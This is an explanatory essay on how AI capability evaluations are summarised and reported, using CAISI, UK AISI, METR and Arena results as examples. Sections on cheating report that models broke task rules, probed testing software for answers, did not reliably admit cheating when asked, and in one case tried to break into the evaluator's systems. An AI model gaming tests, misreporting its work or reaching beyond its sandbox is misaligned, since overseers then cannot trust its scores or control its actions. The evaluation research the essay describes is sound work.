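Exams usually have many students and few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also point out that the standard software was developed for testing humans, whereas the abilities of AI models may be skewed or clustered. Six of CAISI's nine current benchmarks contain 958 items in total, and CAISI has at most 35 models for estimating each item's difficulty. Some of those models are successive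 versions of the same product and probably fail on the same items, so the set provides less information than the same number of unrelated models would.

Saturated benchmarks, which the best models have almost completely solved, do little to distinguish those models. In a fit like CAISI's, an item's influence on a model's estimated ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the item. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.03 when p is 97%. All five models in the GLM-5.2 assessment scored at least 95% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so a third of the table hardly affects how CAISI separates the newest models. A perfect score also can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

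Lucky scores are more likely to set records, but the effect on CAISI's trend lines seems to be small. The intervals in the May evaluation were about ±28 points, which implies a standard error of about 14. If five models were equally good, the highest score among them would be about 16 points too high on average, which is about a third of a month's progress at 50 points a month. The definition of a release may matter more. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and CAISI's definition of a frontier model leaves it unclear whether such a model can hold the record.

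CAISI doesn't explain some details of the fit. The formula is for items that a model either solves or fails, but PortBench, the benchmark on rewriting programs, gives partial credit. CAISI doesn't say how it converted those scores. In May it gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain, but the GLM-5.2 assessment doesn't state the weights.

### Four answers for one model

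GLM-5.2 is a good test case because two governments measured how far it was behind the frontier. Z.ai released it in June 2026 and has since released a newer model. The British results come from UK AISI's July study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

| Test | Statistic | Closest earlier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 15 benchmarks in several subjects | Fitted ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
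| CAISI, hacking benchmarks | Fitted ability, separate scale | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | Mean success rate, five attempts per task | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Mean steps completed, ten runs on the main network | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

CAISI's overall gap is longer than its hacking gap because the overall scale includes work at which GLM-5.2 is weaker. On PortBench, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in CAISI's spring tests.

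Both institutes put the gap in hacking at four months, although they used different tasks and statistics. CAISI fitted an ability score to results from capture-the-flag puzzles, browser exploits and two older benchmarks, whereas AISI averaged success rates. AISI's 70 tasks span four levels of difficulty, from 18 for technical people who know little about hacking to eight for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 kept up with the February models at all four levels. In a check that few official comparisons include, AISI repeated the test on its full set of 96 tasks with 20 times the computing allowance, and the models closest to GLM-5.2 were the same.

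The longer gap comes from attacks on AISI's simulated networks. Attacking the main one, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly less computing than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh, where it stalled. If the exercise had ended at step seven, AISI would have found no gap. AISI regards the networks as weaker evidence, since it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track during a long task.

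The two numbers in AISI's "4 to 7 months" are results from two kinds of test, not the ends of a confidence interval. Neither result has an uncertainty in months. The shaded areas on the chart of network attacks run from the worst to the best of ten runs. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows with more runs, such a range tends to widen.

The headline also applies the range to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is too favourable to that model. On the short tasks, V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new. The leading models must therefore have passed V4 Pro's level at least seven months before its release, and possibly much earlier.

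AISI also reports that the gap has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. Those earlier figures come from internal tests whose scores AISI hasn't published. CAISI's May chart showed a widening gap instead. Both findings can be right, because GLM-5.2 matched models from February, and in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 scored 261 points above Opus 4.6, or about 4.5 times the odds, after little more than two months. A Chinese model can therefore be only four months behind and still be much weaker than the current leaders. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps, so defenders can't count on having four months.

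### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the critics

CAISI's May evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI contrasted this with the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, on which the model looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate of the gap as "approximately 3 to 6 months", so DeepSeek and CAISI disagree by less than the benchmark comparison suggests.

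Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026) contains the most detailed criticism of CAISI's method. They attribute the size of the gap to three of the nine benchmarks. One is CTF Archive, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate from an incomplete test. The others are PortBench, which is private, and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard.

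CAISI's published scores are enough to check this, and the table below combines them in several ways. The average rank is each model's average place among the three models, where 1 is best.

| Method | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |
| Mean of the five domains | 83.1% | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| Mean of the nine benchmarks | 86.6% | 76.9% | 72.1% |
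| Mean without the three disputed benchmarks | 91.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Average rank over the nine benchmarks | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Brand and Lambert correctly calculate that without the three benchmarks, V4 Pro ties with Opus 4.6, which CAISI placed 199 points above it. This doesn't show that CAISI was wrong to include them, because most of the other six are close to saturation and can't separate the models well, and developers have had years to train on some of them. PortBench is private, and ARC-AGI-2's questions are at least partly protected, so a gap on these two is less likely to come from leaked answers. But the eight-month figure depends heavily on three tests, one of them incomplete, even though it sounds like a measurement of AI in general.

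Brand and Lambert also compare the result with Epoch's index, which uses item response theory on a different set of benchmarks. On that index, the gap has been between three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1, its first well-known reasoning model, in January 2025. At 50 points a month, CAISI's interval of ±28 points for V4 Pro equals just over half a month either way. The choice of benchmarks seems to shift the gap by several times as much, and the error bars on CAISI's chart don't include it. Without running new tests, CAISI could refit the scale leaving out one benchmark at a time and publish the range of gaps.

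Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI runs all models in the same simple agent program with a fixed budget, while customers use products such as Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in them. They want evaluators to use the program and prompts that work best for each model. That would better measure what users can get, but it would compare combinations of model and software, and the American models might gain as much as the Chinese ones. Brand and Lambert disagree about the true gap. Lambert believes the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

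The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares CAISI's chart with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the gap between the two countries has stayed fairly steady. It adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's best defense against that suspicion is that it fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them by their results. It also gave the models equal computing budgets to make them comparable, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up.

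CAISI does not appear to have answered the critics publicly. In May it promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future". The GLM-5.2 appendix supplied part of it in July, and NIST lists no separate write-up among CAISI's later publications.

CAISI also changed the set of benchmarks between the two assessments without giving a reason. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench to the main table, and the total went from 16 benchmarks to 15. The gaps of eight months in May and six in July are therefore on different scales, so the decrease doesn't by itself show that China is catching up. CAISI could have prevented this misreading by publishing scores for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on the new scale.

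The same caution applies to the joint assessment of Kimi K3, also from July. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, but used more tasks for the other models. They disclosed this and showed a wider interval for Kimi K3, but readers can't tell from the interval how the model would have done on the tests it didn't take.

### Other ways to sum up many tests

Evaluators who don't want to fit abilities can choose from several other summaries. Each needs its own details before readers can interpret it.

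| Summary | What the evaluator should publish with it |
|---|---|
| Fitted ability | The formula, benchmarks and weights, the treatment of partial credit, every model's score with its interval, and the result without each benchmark |
| Gap in months | The rule for frontier models, the models on the line and its start date, whether the gap looks back or ahead, and an interval in months |
| Mean of benchmarks | The benchmarks, their weights and the version of the set |
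| Rank | The number of models, the scores behind the ranks and which neighbours differ by more than chance |
| Time horizon | The success rate it refers to, the source of the human times, the version of the task set and how many tasks the model still fails |
| Doubling time | The quantity that doubles, the period, the models in the fit and an interval |

A plain mean is the easiest summary to check, since anyone with the table can recalculate it, but it still involves a choice of weights. In CAISI's May results, Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 4.8 points if each benchmark counts equally and by 7.7 if each domain does. The first gap is smaller because it gives more weight to three mathematics benchmarks on which the two models score almost the same. The benchmarks also have to change as models improve. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that the focus of testing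 shifts every 12 to 18 months. An index therefore needs a version number, and its publisher should rescore old models when the benchmarks change.

Ranks require no assumption about the spacing between scores, but they discard the size of every difference. Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro have almost the same average rank in the table above because a lead of two points in mathematics counts as much as a lead of 17 in abstract reasoning. Ranks also depend on how many models developers release. A company that splits one improvement into ten small releases will push an older rival down ten places.

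METR's time horizon has a unit that people outside the field can understand. METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its basic form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success declines on longer tasks. The formula is closely related to CAISI's, except that a task's difficulty comes from the human time instead of the models' results. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. A user who needs 80% reliability should therefore think of it as a one-hour model. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

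The current version is Time Horizon 1.1, from January 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This version uses the same method as the March 2025 original but has more tasks. METR publishes the data and the analysis code, so outsiders can repeat the fit under other assumptions, which they can't do with CAISI's scale.

The time horizon's weakness is that it has too few hard tasks. Even at its launch, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 13 times the lower, or about 3.7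 doublings, which would be about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubled every four months. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy."

Saturation also makes statistical choices more important. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an error in regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. Correcting it cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, which made the trend slightly less steep. An evaluator who reports a time horizon for a very strong model could give a lower limit, such as "at least five hours", instead of a point estimate.

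AISI prefers doubling times in some of its public statements. The summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes performance in some areas as "doubling every eight months". A doubling time makes sense only for a quantity that can keep doubling, such as the length of tasks a model can complete; a success rate of 60% can't double. The doubling time is the number of months divided by the number of doublings. If the longest task that models can complete grows from one hour to eight in two years, it has doubled three times, or once every eight months. If the final length could be anywhere from four to 16 hours, there were between two and four doublings, and the doubling time is between six and 12 months. After another two years, the faster rate would give tasks four times as long as the slower one, even from the same starting point.

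## Accounting for every model and every run

An evaluator who leaves out a model or discards an attempt can change an average, an ability scale or a gap in months. Clinical trial reports include a diagram that tracks patients from recruitment to analysis. An AI comparison can use the same kind of diagram to track first the models and then their attempts.

### A flow diagram for a comparison

Suppose an institute has a list of leading developers and wants to compare the models they released in the first half of 2026. It plans to give each model four attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks, for a total of 200 attempts per model.

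```
MODELS
Eligible (listed developer, released Jan-June 2026)       14
   |-- no access: 3 (2 developers declined, 1 withdrew its model)
Accessible                                                11
   |-- not tested: 2 (arrived after testing had ended)
Tested                                                     9
   |-- excluded: 1 (tools failed in all 200 attempts)
Analysed                                                   8

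ATTEMPTS BY THE 8 MODELS
Planned (50 tasks x 4 attempts x 8 models)             1,600
   |-- added: 40 to replace crashed attempts
Started                                                1,640
   |-- excluded: 46 (the institute's servers crashed)
Analysed                                               1,594
```

The institute has to write the eligibility rule before it starts testing. Otherwise it can call the eight models it ended up with "the leading models", and readers won't notice that six others are missing. The report needs to give the number of models excluded and the reason for each, because a developer refusing access raises different questions from a model arriving late.

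Totals can hide differences between models, so the institute should also publish the counts for each model. The table shows two of the eight models separately. "Other failures" includes attempts that used up their computing budget.

| Model | Planned | Crashed | Replaced | Analysed | Passed within the rules | Passed by cheating | Refused | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 3 | 3 | 200 | 102 | 18 | 2 | 78 |
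| B | 200 | 21 | 15 | 194 | 97 | 6 | 0 | 91 |
| Other six | 1,200 | 22 | 22 | 1,200 | 631 | 28 | 59 | 482 |
| Total | 1,600 | 46 | 40 | 1,594 | 830 | 52 | 61 | 651 |

If passes by cheating count as failures, A scores 51% (102 of 200) and B scores 50% (97 of 194). B's developer ended access before the institute could replace six of the crashed attempts. If all six had succeeded, B would have scored 51.5%, ahead of A, so the missing attempts alone make the order uncertain. B also had nearly half of all the crashes. This may be because B worked longer on each task, or because the institute's software suited it badly, in which case its score is probably too low.

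### Which models are in the set

The three models the institute couldn't get may affect its conclusions more than some of the eight it analysed. For example, if one of the three was the first closed model to reach the level of the best open-weight model, the institute will understate the gap in months.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems but doesn't name them in its own results. Readers therefore can't tell whether a particular model is included, whether the hacking and biology charts cover the same models, or whether one company's releases account for most of a rise in scores. They also can't compare AISI's scores with the developers' own.

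AISI plots each model at its original release date, but for some models from before 2025 it tested a later version, and readers can't see which points this affects. If the later versions were better, the early scores are too high for their dates, and AISI warns that it may therefore be underestimating the pace of improvement.

AISI said it left out the names because it wanted to show trends rather than compare models. This is a fair reason, since a line showing the best result so far can show progress without names, and a league table would have drawn attention to who was winning. Anonymity may also make developers more willing to grant early access, though AISI doesn't give this as a reason. Leaving out the names was a choice for one publication, not a general policy. AISI had published evaluations of named models, including OpenAI's o1, in 2024, and it has published many more in 2026. It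 could have kept the charts anonymous and still listed the models tested, with the charts each one appears in.

### Missing and estimated scores

In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, two of DeepSeek V4 Pro's nine results are incomplete. The ExploitBench entry is "N/A", and the CTF Archive Diamond entry is an estimate from a subset of the puzzles.

CAISI gives no reason for the "N/A". It can hardly be lack of access, because anyone can download V4 Pro. An evaluator that uses such a mark should add a note explaining whether it never ran the test, ran it and had technical trouble, or has a result that it isn't publishing. It should also state whether the model is still placed on the overall scale, since that placement would be based on fewer tests than those of neighbouring models.

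When a score is estimated, readers need the number of items attempted, the raw score on them, an interval for the estimate and an explanation of how the evaluator chose the items. Suppose an AI model attempted 100 of the 285 puzzles and solved 40, and the evaluator estimates 32% for the whole set. The estimate is below 40% because the statistical model treats the unattempted puzzles as harder. The AI model's actual score on the whole set could have been anywhere from 14%, if it had failed all the remaining puzzles, to 79%, if it had solved them all. A random subset is fairly safe, but puzzles that happened to finish before time ran out are probably easier than the rest.

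Other results in the same table also seem to be incomplete, though the table doesn't mark them. On SWE-Bench Verified, which has 489 software bugs, four of the five models' standard errors match the simple formula for 489 results. By that formula, V4 Pro's score of 73.6% should have a standard error of 2.0 points, but the table gives 2.8, which would fit only about 250 bugs. On SMT 2025, a set of 58 mathematics problems, the other models' scores fit four attempts at every problem, while Mythos Preview's 95.0% ± 3.5 fits about 40 answers in total. No whole number of right answers in one, two, three or four complete runs would give 95.0%. These are inferences from the published figures, and CAISI may have another explanation. A column with the number of answers behind each score would show whether any are missing.

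### Publishing the best of many

Evaluators can also leave out whole models that they or a developer have tested. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models using ratings calculated from visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models from 42 developers, using data on about two million of these contests. It found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants under anonymous labels, while the public saw a score only for the model that the developer later released. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. It also found that Arena had stopped or almost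 stopped showing 205 models to voters without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 names. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the top-scoring variant will look about 4 points better than it is, because the largest of 27 such errors averages 2.0 standard errors. The excess would be 1.1 points with two variants, 3.1 with ten and 4.5 with 50, so most of it comes from the first few variants. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, three variants at a time, which would still leave an excess of 1.7 points.

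To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference was within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer can benefit from publishing the higher score even when the difference is due to chance.

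The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. The paper's simulation is little help, because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants and another reports about 50 points for 20. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to fade as new votes arrive. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also reasonably objects that the simulation mixes random error with real differences between variants, and that helping a developer find its best variant is one purpose of a benchmark.

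Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each measurement again has a standard error of 2. The top-scoring variant will average about 7 points above the group's mean, of which about 5 are real and 2 are luck. Users get the 5 points if the developer releases that variant. But a rival that entered only one variant couldn't pick the best of several, so the ranking partly reflects how many variants each company tried. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first reply didn't address this kind of cherry-picking, and pointed out that the hidden scores would help outsiders judge how well each company is doing.

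Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before its release, but requires only "enough" new votes. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), had the same rule. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired from voting. Developers may still test several variants, and Arena still shares those results only with them.

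Waiting for new votes doesn't remove the bias if the old votes still count. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, nearly 7 of LMArena's 11 points would remain. Arena could avoid this by counting only the new votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, so it has the means to do this. Arena gives no reason for the change in the log.

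A developer that compares several versions of a model before release can introduce the same bias into its system card. The card should state how many versions the developer scored and whether the published result comes from a fresh test of the version it chose.

### Passes by cheating

The fullest official study of cheating is AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026. It defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit. Hacking tests need a precise definition because the model is supposed to break into the target. AISI also observed models attacking other systems, searching the internet for the solution and probing the testing software for the answer, which they weren't supposed to do.

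AISI used another language model to search records of the tests for cheating. Every model in the study tried to cheat in some runs, unprompted. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. The rates include failed attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating would have raised the scores. They are also lower bounds, since the monitoring model misses some cases.

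Asking the models whether they cheated is not a reliable check, because their answers did not consistently disclose it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people review the records before it publishes a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. The study doesn't report how many passes the reviewers overturned, or whether AISI counts those runs as failures or excludes them.

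Model A in the invented comparison shows why that matters. It passed 120 of its 200 attempts, 18 of them by cheating.

| Treatment of the 18 cheats | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 120/200 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 102/200 | 51% |
| Drop them | 102/182 | 56% |

The 51% is the share of attempts in which the model solved the task within the rules, and it is the best choice for a headline. It may understate what the model can do, since the model might have succeeded honestly in some of the 18 attempts if it had found no shortcut. Dropping those 18 attempts assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it. The institute can find out by closing the loopholes and repeating the 18 attempts. Until then, it should publish the three counts, from which readers can calculate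 all three scores.

Undetected cheats would lower the honest score further. If the institute's checks catch 80% of successful cheats, probably four or five of the 102 remaining passes were also cheats, and the score should be about 49%.

The choice can matter far more for a time horizon. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Counting cheating runs as failures, METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The 95% interval for the first figure, 5 to 40 hours, excludes the other two because it allows for random variation but not for a different scoring rule.

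Dropping the cheats also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it most needed, and the interval for that estimate stretched from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures but considered none of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This was a good way to report a spoiled test, because readers who saw only the 11.3 hours could not have known how much the estimate depended on the rule.

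### Crashes, refusals and the logs

Spoiled attempts can also make a model look worse than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of both kinds of error from public records and earlier studies. In some agent tests, problems with tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks made Claude Sonnet 4.5's result 16% too low. In an airline customer service benchmark, faulty and ambiguous tasks led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could succeed on all five attempts.

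A score alone doesn't show any of this, so somebody has to read the logs, which record what the model received, what it wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of AISI, CAISI and METR, describe how to do this at scale in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. They recommend starting with a question, which can be broad, and reading some logs by hand. Researchers then make the question precise, build an automated scanner to answer it and check the scanner's results against the judgements of people who, ideally, haven't seen those results. If the scanner reports only the cases it finds, researchers should also read a sample of the logs it didn't flag to estimate how many cases it missed.

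The guide's running example is a hacking test on which a model did unexpectedly badly. The researchers found that it sometimes declined to take an important step, or gave up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these cases, since models refuse in different ways and some start doing something else. The researchers therefore used four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to try. An evaluator who counts only explicit refusals will sometimes mistake unwillingness for inability.

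Dubois and colleagues also filter out empty and incomplete runs and check that every model has the same number of runs on each test. The check is useful, but filtering out runs can bias a score. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 easy attempts and 20 of 100 hard ones, for a score of 50%. If half of the hard attempts crash at random and the evaluator drops them, 90 passes remain out of 150, and the score rises to 60%. This can happen even when every model has the same number of runs. The evaluator should rerun the crashed attempts or, if that isn't possible, calculate each task's success rate before averaging over tasks.

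### Rules for excluding attempts

The evaluator should write the rules before seeing any scores and apply them to every model. The rules should depend on what went wrong, not on whether the attempt passed.

| What happened | Treatment | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's servers crashed | Replace the attempt | Crashes and replacements for each model |
| The model broke its own tools or used up its budget | Count a failure | The budget and the number of such attempts |
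| The model refused | Count a failure when testing a product; report separately when testing ability | Refusals for each model and the score without them |
| The model passed by cheating | Count a failure, and repeat with the loophole closed | The number of cheats and how the evaluator looked for them |
| The task was impossible or the answer key was wrong | Repair or remove the task for every model | The tasks affected and the scores before and after |

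A publication should still report an attempt that it excludes from the score. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. This attempt at the task can't be used to judge whether the model could have solved a working version, but it was one of the most important observations in the study.

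Evaluators also have to look equally hard for problems in every model's results. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 attempts, and a broken tool caused ten of each model's 40 failures. If the evaluator repairs the tool and repeats those ten attempts for only one model, and six succeed, that model will lead by 66% to 60%. Developers are especially likely to do this by accident, because they know their own model well and investigate when it does worse than they expected. Repeating failures without establishing a cause is even worse. If each new attempt has a 60% chance of success, repeating all 40 failures would raise the score to 84%, even if nothing was wrong with the test.

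## Stating which version was tested and whether safeguards were on

Even a full count of attempts is of little use to readers who don't know which system made them. "Claude Fable 5", for example, names a product that combines trained weights, the computers that run them, standing instructions, tools and filters. Anthropic can change most of these parts without changing the name. A report therefore has to describe the configuration, much as a clinical trial report gives a drug's dose and form along with its name.

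The best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators record the model's version, the company that hosted it, the exact version of the testing code and all the settings. Without these details, people may be unable to interpret the logs later, let alone repeat the test.

### Versions and dates

Developers often let customers request a model by a general name, which leads to the newest version, or by a dated name, which stays with one version. An evaluator should use the dated name and report it with the test dates. The files of an open-weight model can change too, so the report should include the code that identifies the exact files tested. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 names the website the weights came from but gives neither the code nor the test dates.

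The version of a model tested before release can differ a lot from the one people get. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, repeated it on the released o3 in April 2025 and measured 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI had told the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. The released model also ran with less computing power than the preview, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the change of version.

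Also in April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a rating that put it second on Chatbot Arena. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not to the weights Meta had released. Meta disclosed this in the announcement, but in a few words that were easy to miss beside the rating, and LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

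### Host and precision

The International Network warns that different hosts can serve the same model "with materially different capabilities", for instance because they limit how much text it can take in. Software faults can also degrade a model in ways that are hard to spot in a total score.

In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the same mathematics problems on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through multiple commercial hosts. The model scored 93% at several hosts but 80% on Microsoft's Azure, where outdated software did not apply the reasoning-effort setting. An evaluator who tested only on Azure would have attributed the lower score to the model itself.

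Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. A weight can take up to 65,536 different values at 16 bits, but only 256 at 8 bits. Halving the bits halves the memory the weights need, but the rounding may reduce accuracy. The compressed form of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested uses 8 bits. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on the GPQA-Diamond science questions and a set of mathematics problems to check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had damaged the model.

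The check is good practice and would have caught a fault like the one on Azure, but it would probably have missed a loss of two or three points, since GLM-5.2's score on GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of 2.0. Both tests also require only short answers. Small errors might do more harm in a task where the model takes hundreds of steps and each depends on the ones before.

### Prompts, tools and elicitation

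A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The version in a company's own app usually has one, but the version developers build on may not. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mentions some child safety problems that Anthropic largely dealt with by changing its app's system prompt. Someone who tests the model without that prompt may still find them.

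CAISI's mathematics prompt was only a few lines long but raised scores by 5–10%. CAISI printed it in full but didn't make clear whether all five models received it. If only GLM-5.2 did, the comparison in mathematics depends on the prompt. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8% on the three mathematics benchmarks, and taking even five points off each would put it last of the five on all three. If every model received the prompt, this problem goes away, though a prompt from Z.ai might still suit Z.ai's model best.

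Tools matter most when the answer isn't in the training data. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude used web search for 92–95% of questions about the American midterms. A test with search off would therefore have measured behavior that users of the app rarely see.

For agents, the evaluator also has to name the program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. CAISI used the standard agent in Inspect, AISI's testing software. It warned that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the system prompt, the agent program and the budget. For ExploitBench, CAISI adapted the agent to match the benchmark's public version and turned on an option called AutoNudge. CAISI doesn't explain the option, but the name suggests that the software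 prompts the model to continue when it stops, which could raise a score considerably.

The International Network's guide separates grading from the earlier steps when considering how far an evaluator should adapt the set-up to each model. Graders should always treat all models alike. Prompts and settings can differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are poor evidence of its ability. But an evaluator who tries ten prompts on the same items and publishes the best score is in effect reporting the best of ten runs.

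The guide's remedy is to divide the benchmark. The evaluator explores with two to five items, tunes the prompts on 70–80% of the items, and computes the published score from the remaining 20–30%. The evaluator also records the settings tried and rejected. This removes the bias but makes the score less precise. If CAISI had kept only 20–30% of its 285 hacking puzzles for the final score, GLM-5.2's standard error would have been between 5 and 6.5 points instead of 2.9. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and for a benchmark of this size I would tune on far fewer items, or on a different benchmark.

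### Reasoning effort and budgets

Many models have a setting for how long they reason before they answer. Raising it from low to medium added 12 points to the released o3's score on ARC-AGI-1. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at its maximum setting but doesn't give the setting for the American models. If it left them at a lower default, the gap between the countries is larger than its table shows.

A budget limits how much an agent can do before the evaluator stops it, and evaluators often state it in tokens, the pieces of words in which models read and write. The unit needs care because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. CAISI counts "weighted tokens", using this formula:

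output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads 300,000 distinct tokens, but rereads so much that its total input is 10 million. Its weighted total is 669,000 (400,000 + 69,000 + 200,000). That is within the one million CAISI allowed on the hacking puzzles and on PortBench, but over the 500,000 it allowed on SWE-Bench Verified. The agent's unweighted total is 10.4 million. A limit of "one million tokens" reported without the formula could therefore refer to budgets that differ by a factor of ten or more.

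CAISI limited ExploitBench differently, to 300 messages from the model per task. Under this limit, a model that does a lot in each message gets further than one that takes small steps, even if both use the same computing power.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's description of how it tested GLM-5.2 takes up less than two pages, and other evaluators could copy most of it. UK AISI and CAISI disclosed much less in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

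| Detail | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Weights downloaded from the website Hugging Face | The model released on 16 July 2026 |
| Dates of testing | Not stated | Not stated, but within a week of release |
| Host | CAISI's own cloud servers | Not stated |
| Precision | 8 bits | Not stated |
| System prompt | As Z.ai recommends, plus the mathematics prompt | Not stated |
| Agent program | Inspect's standard agent, adapted for ExploitBench | Not stated |
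| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Not stated |
| Budget | Weighted tokens or messages, by benchmark | 100 million tokens on the simulated network; not stated for ExploitBench |
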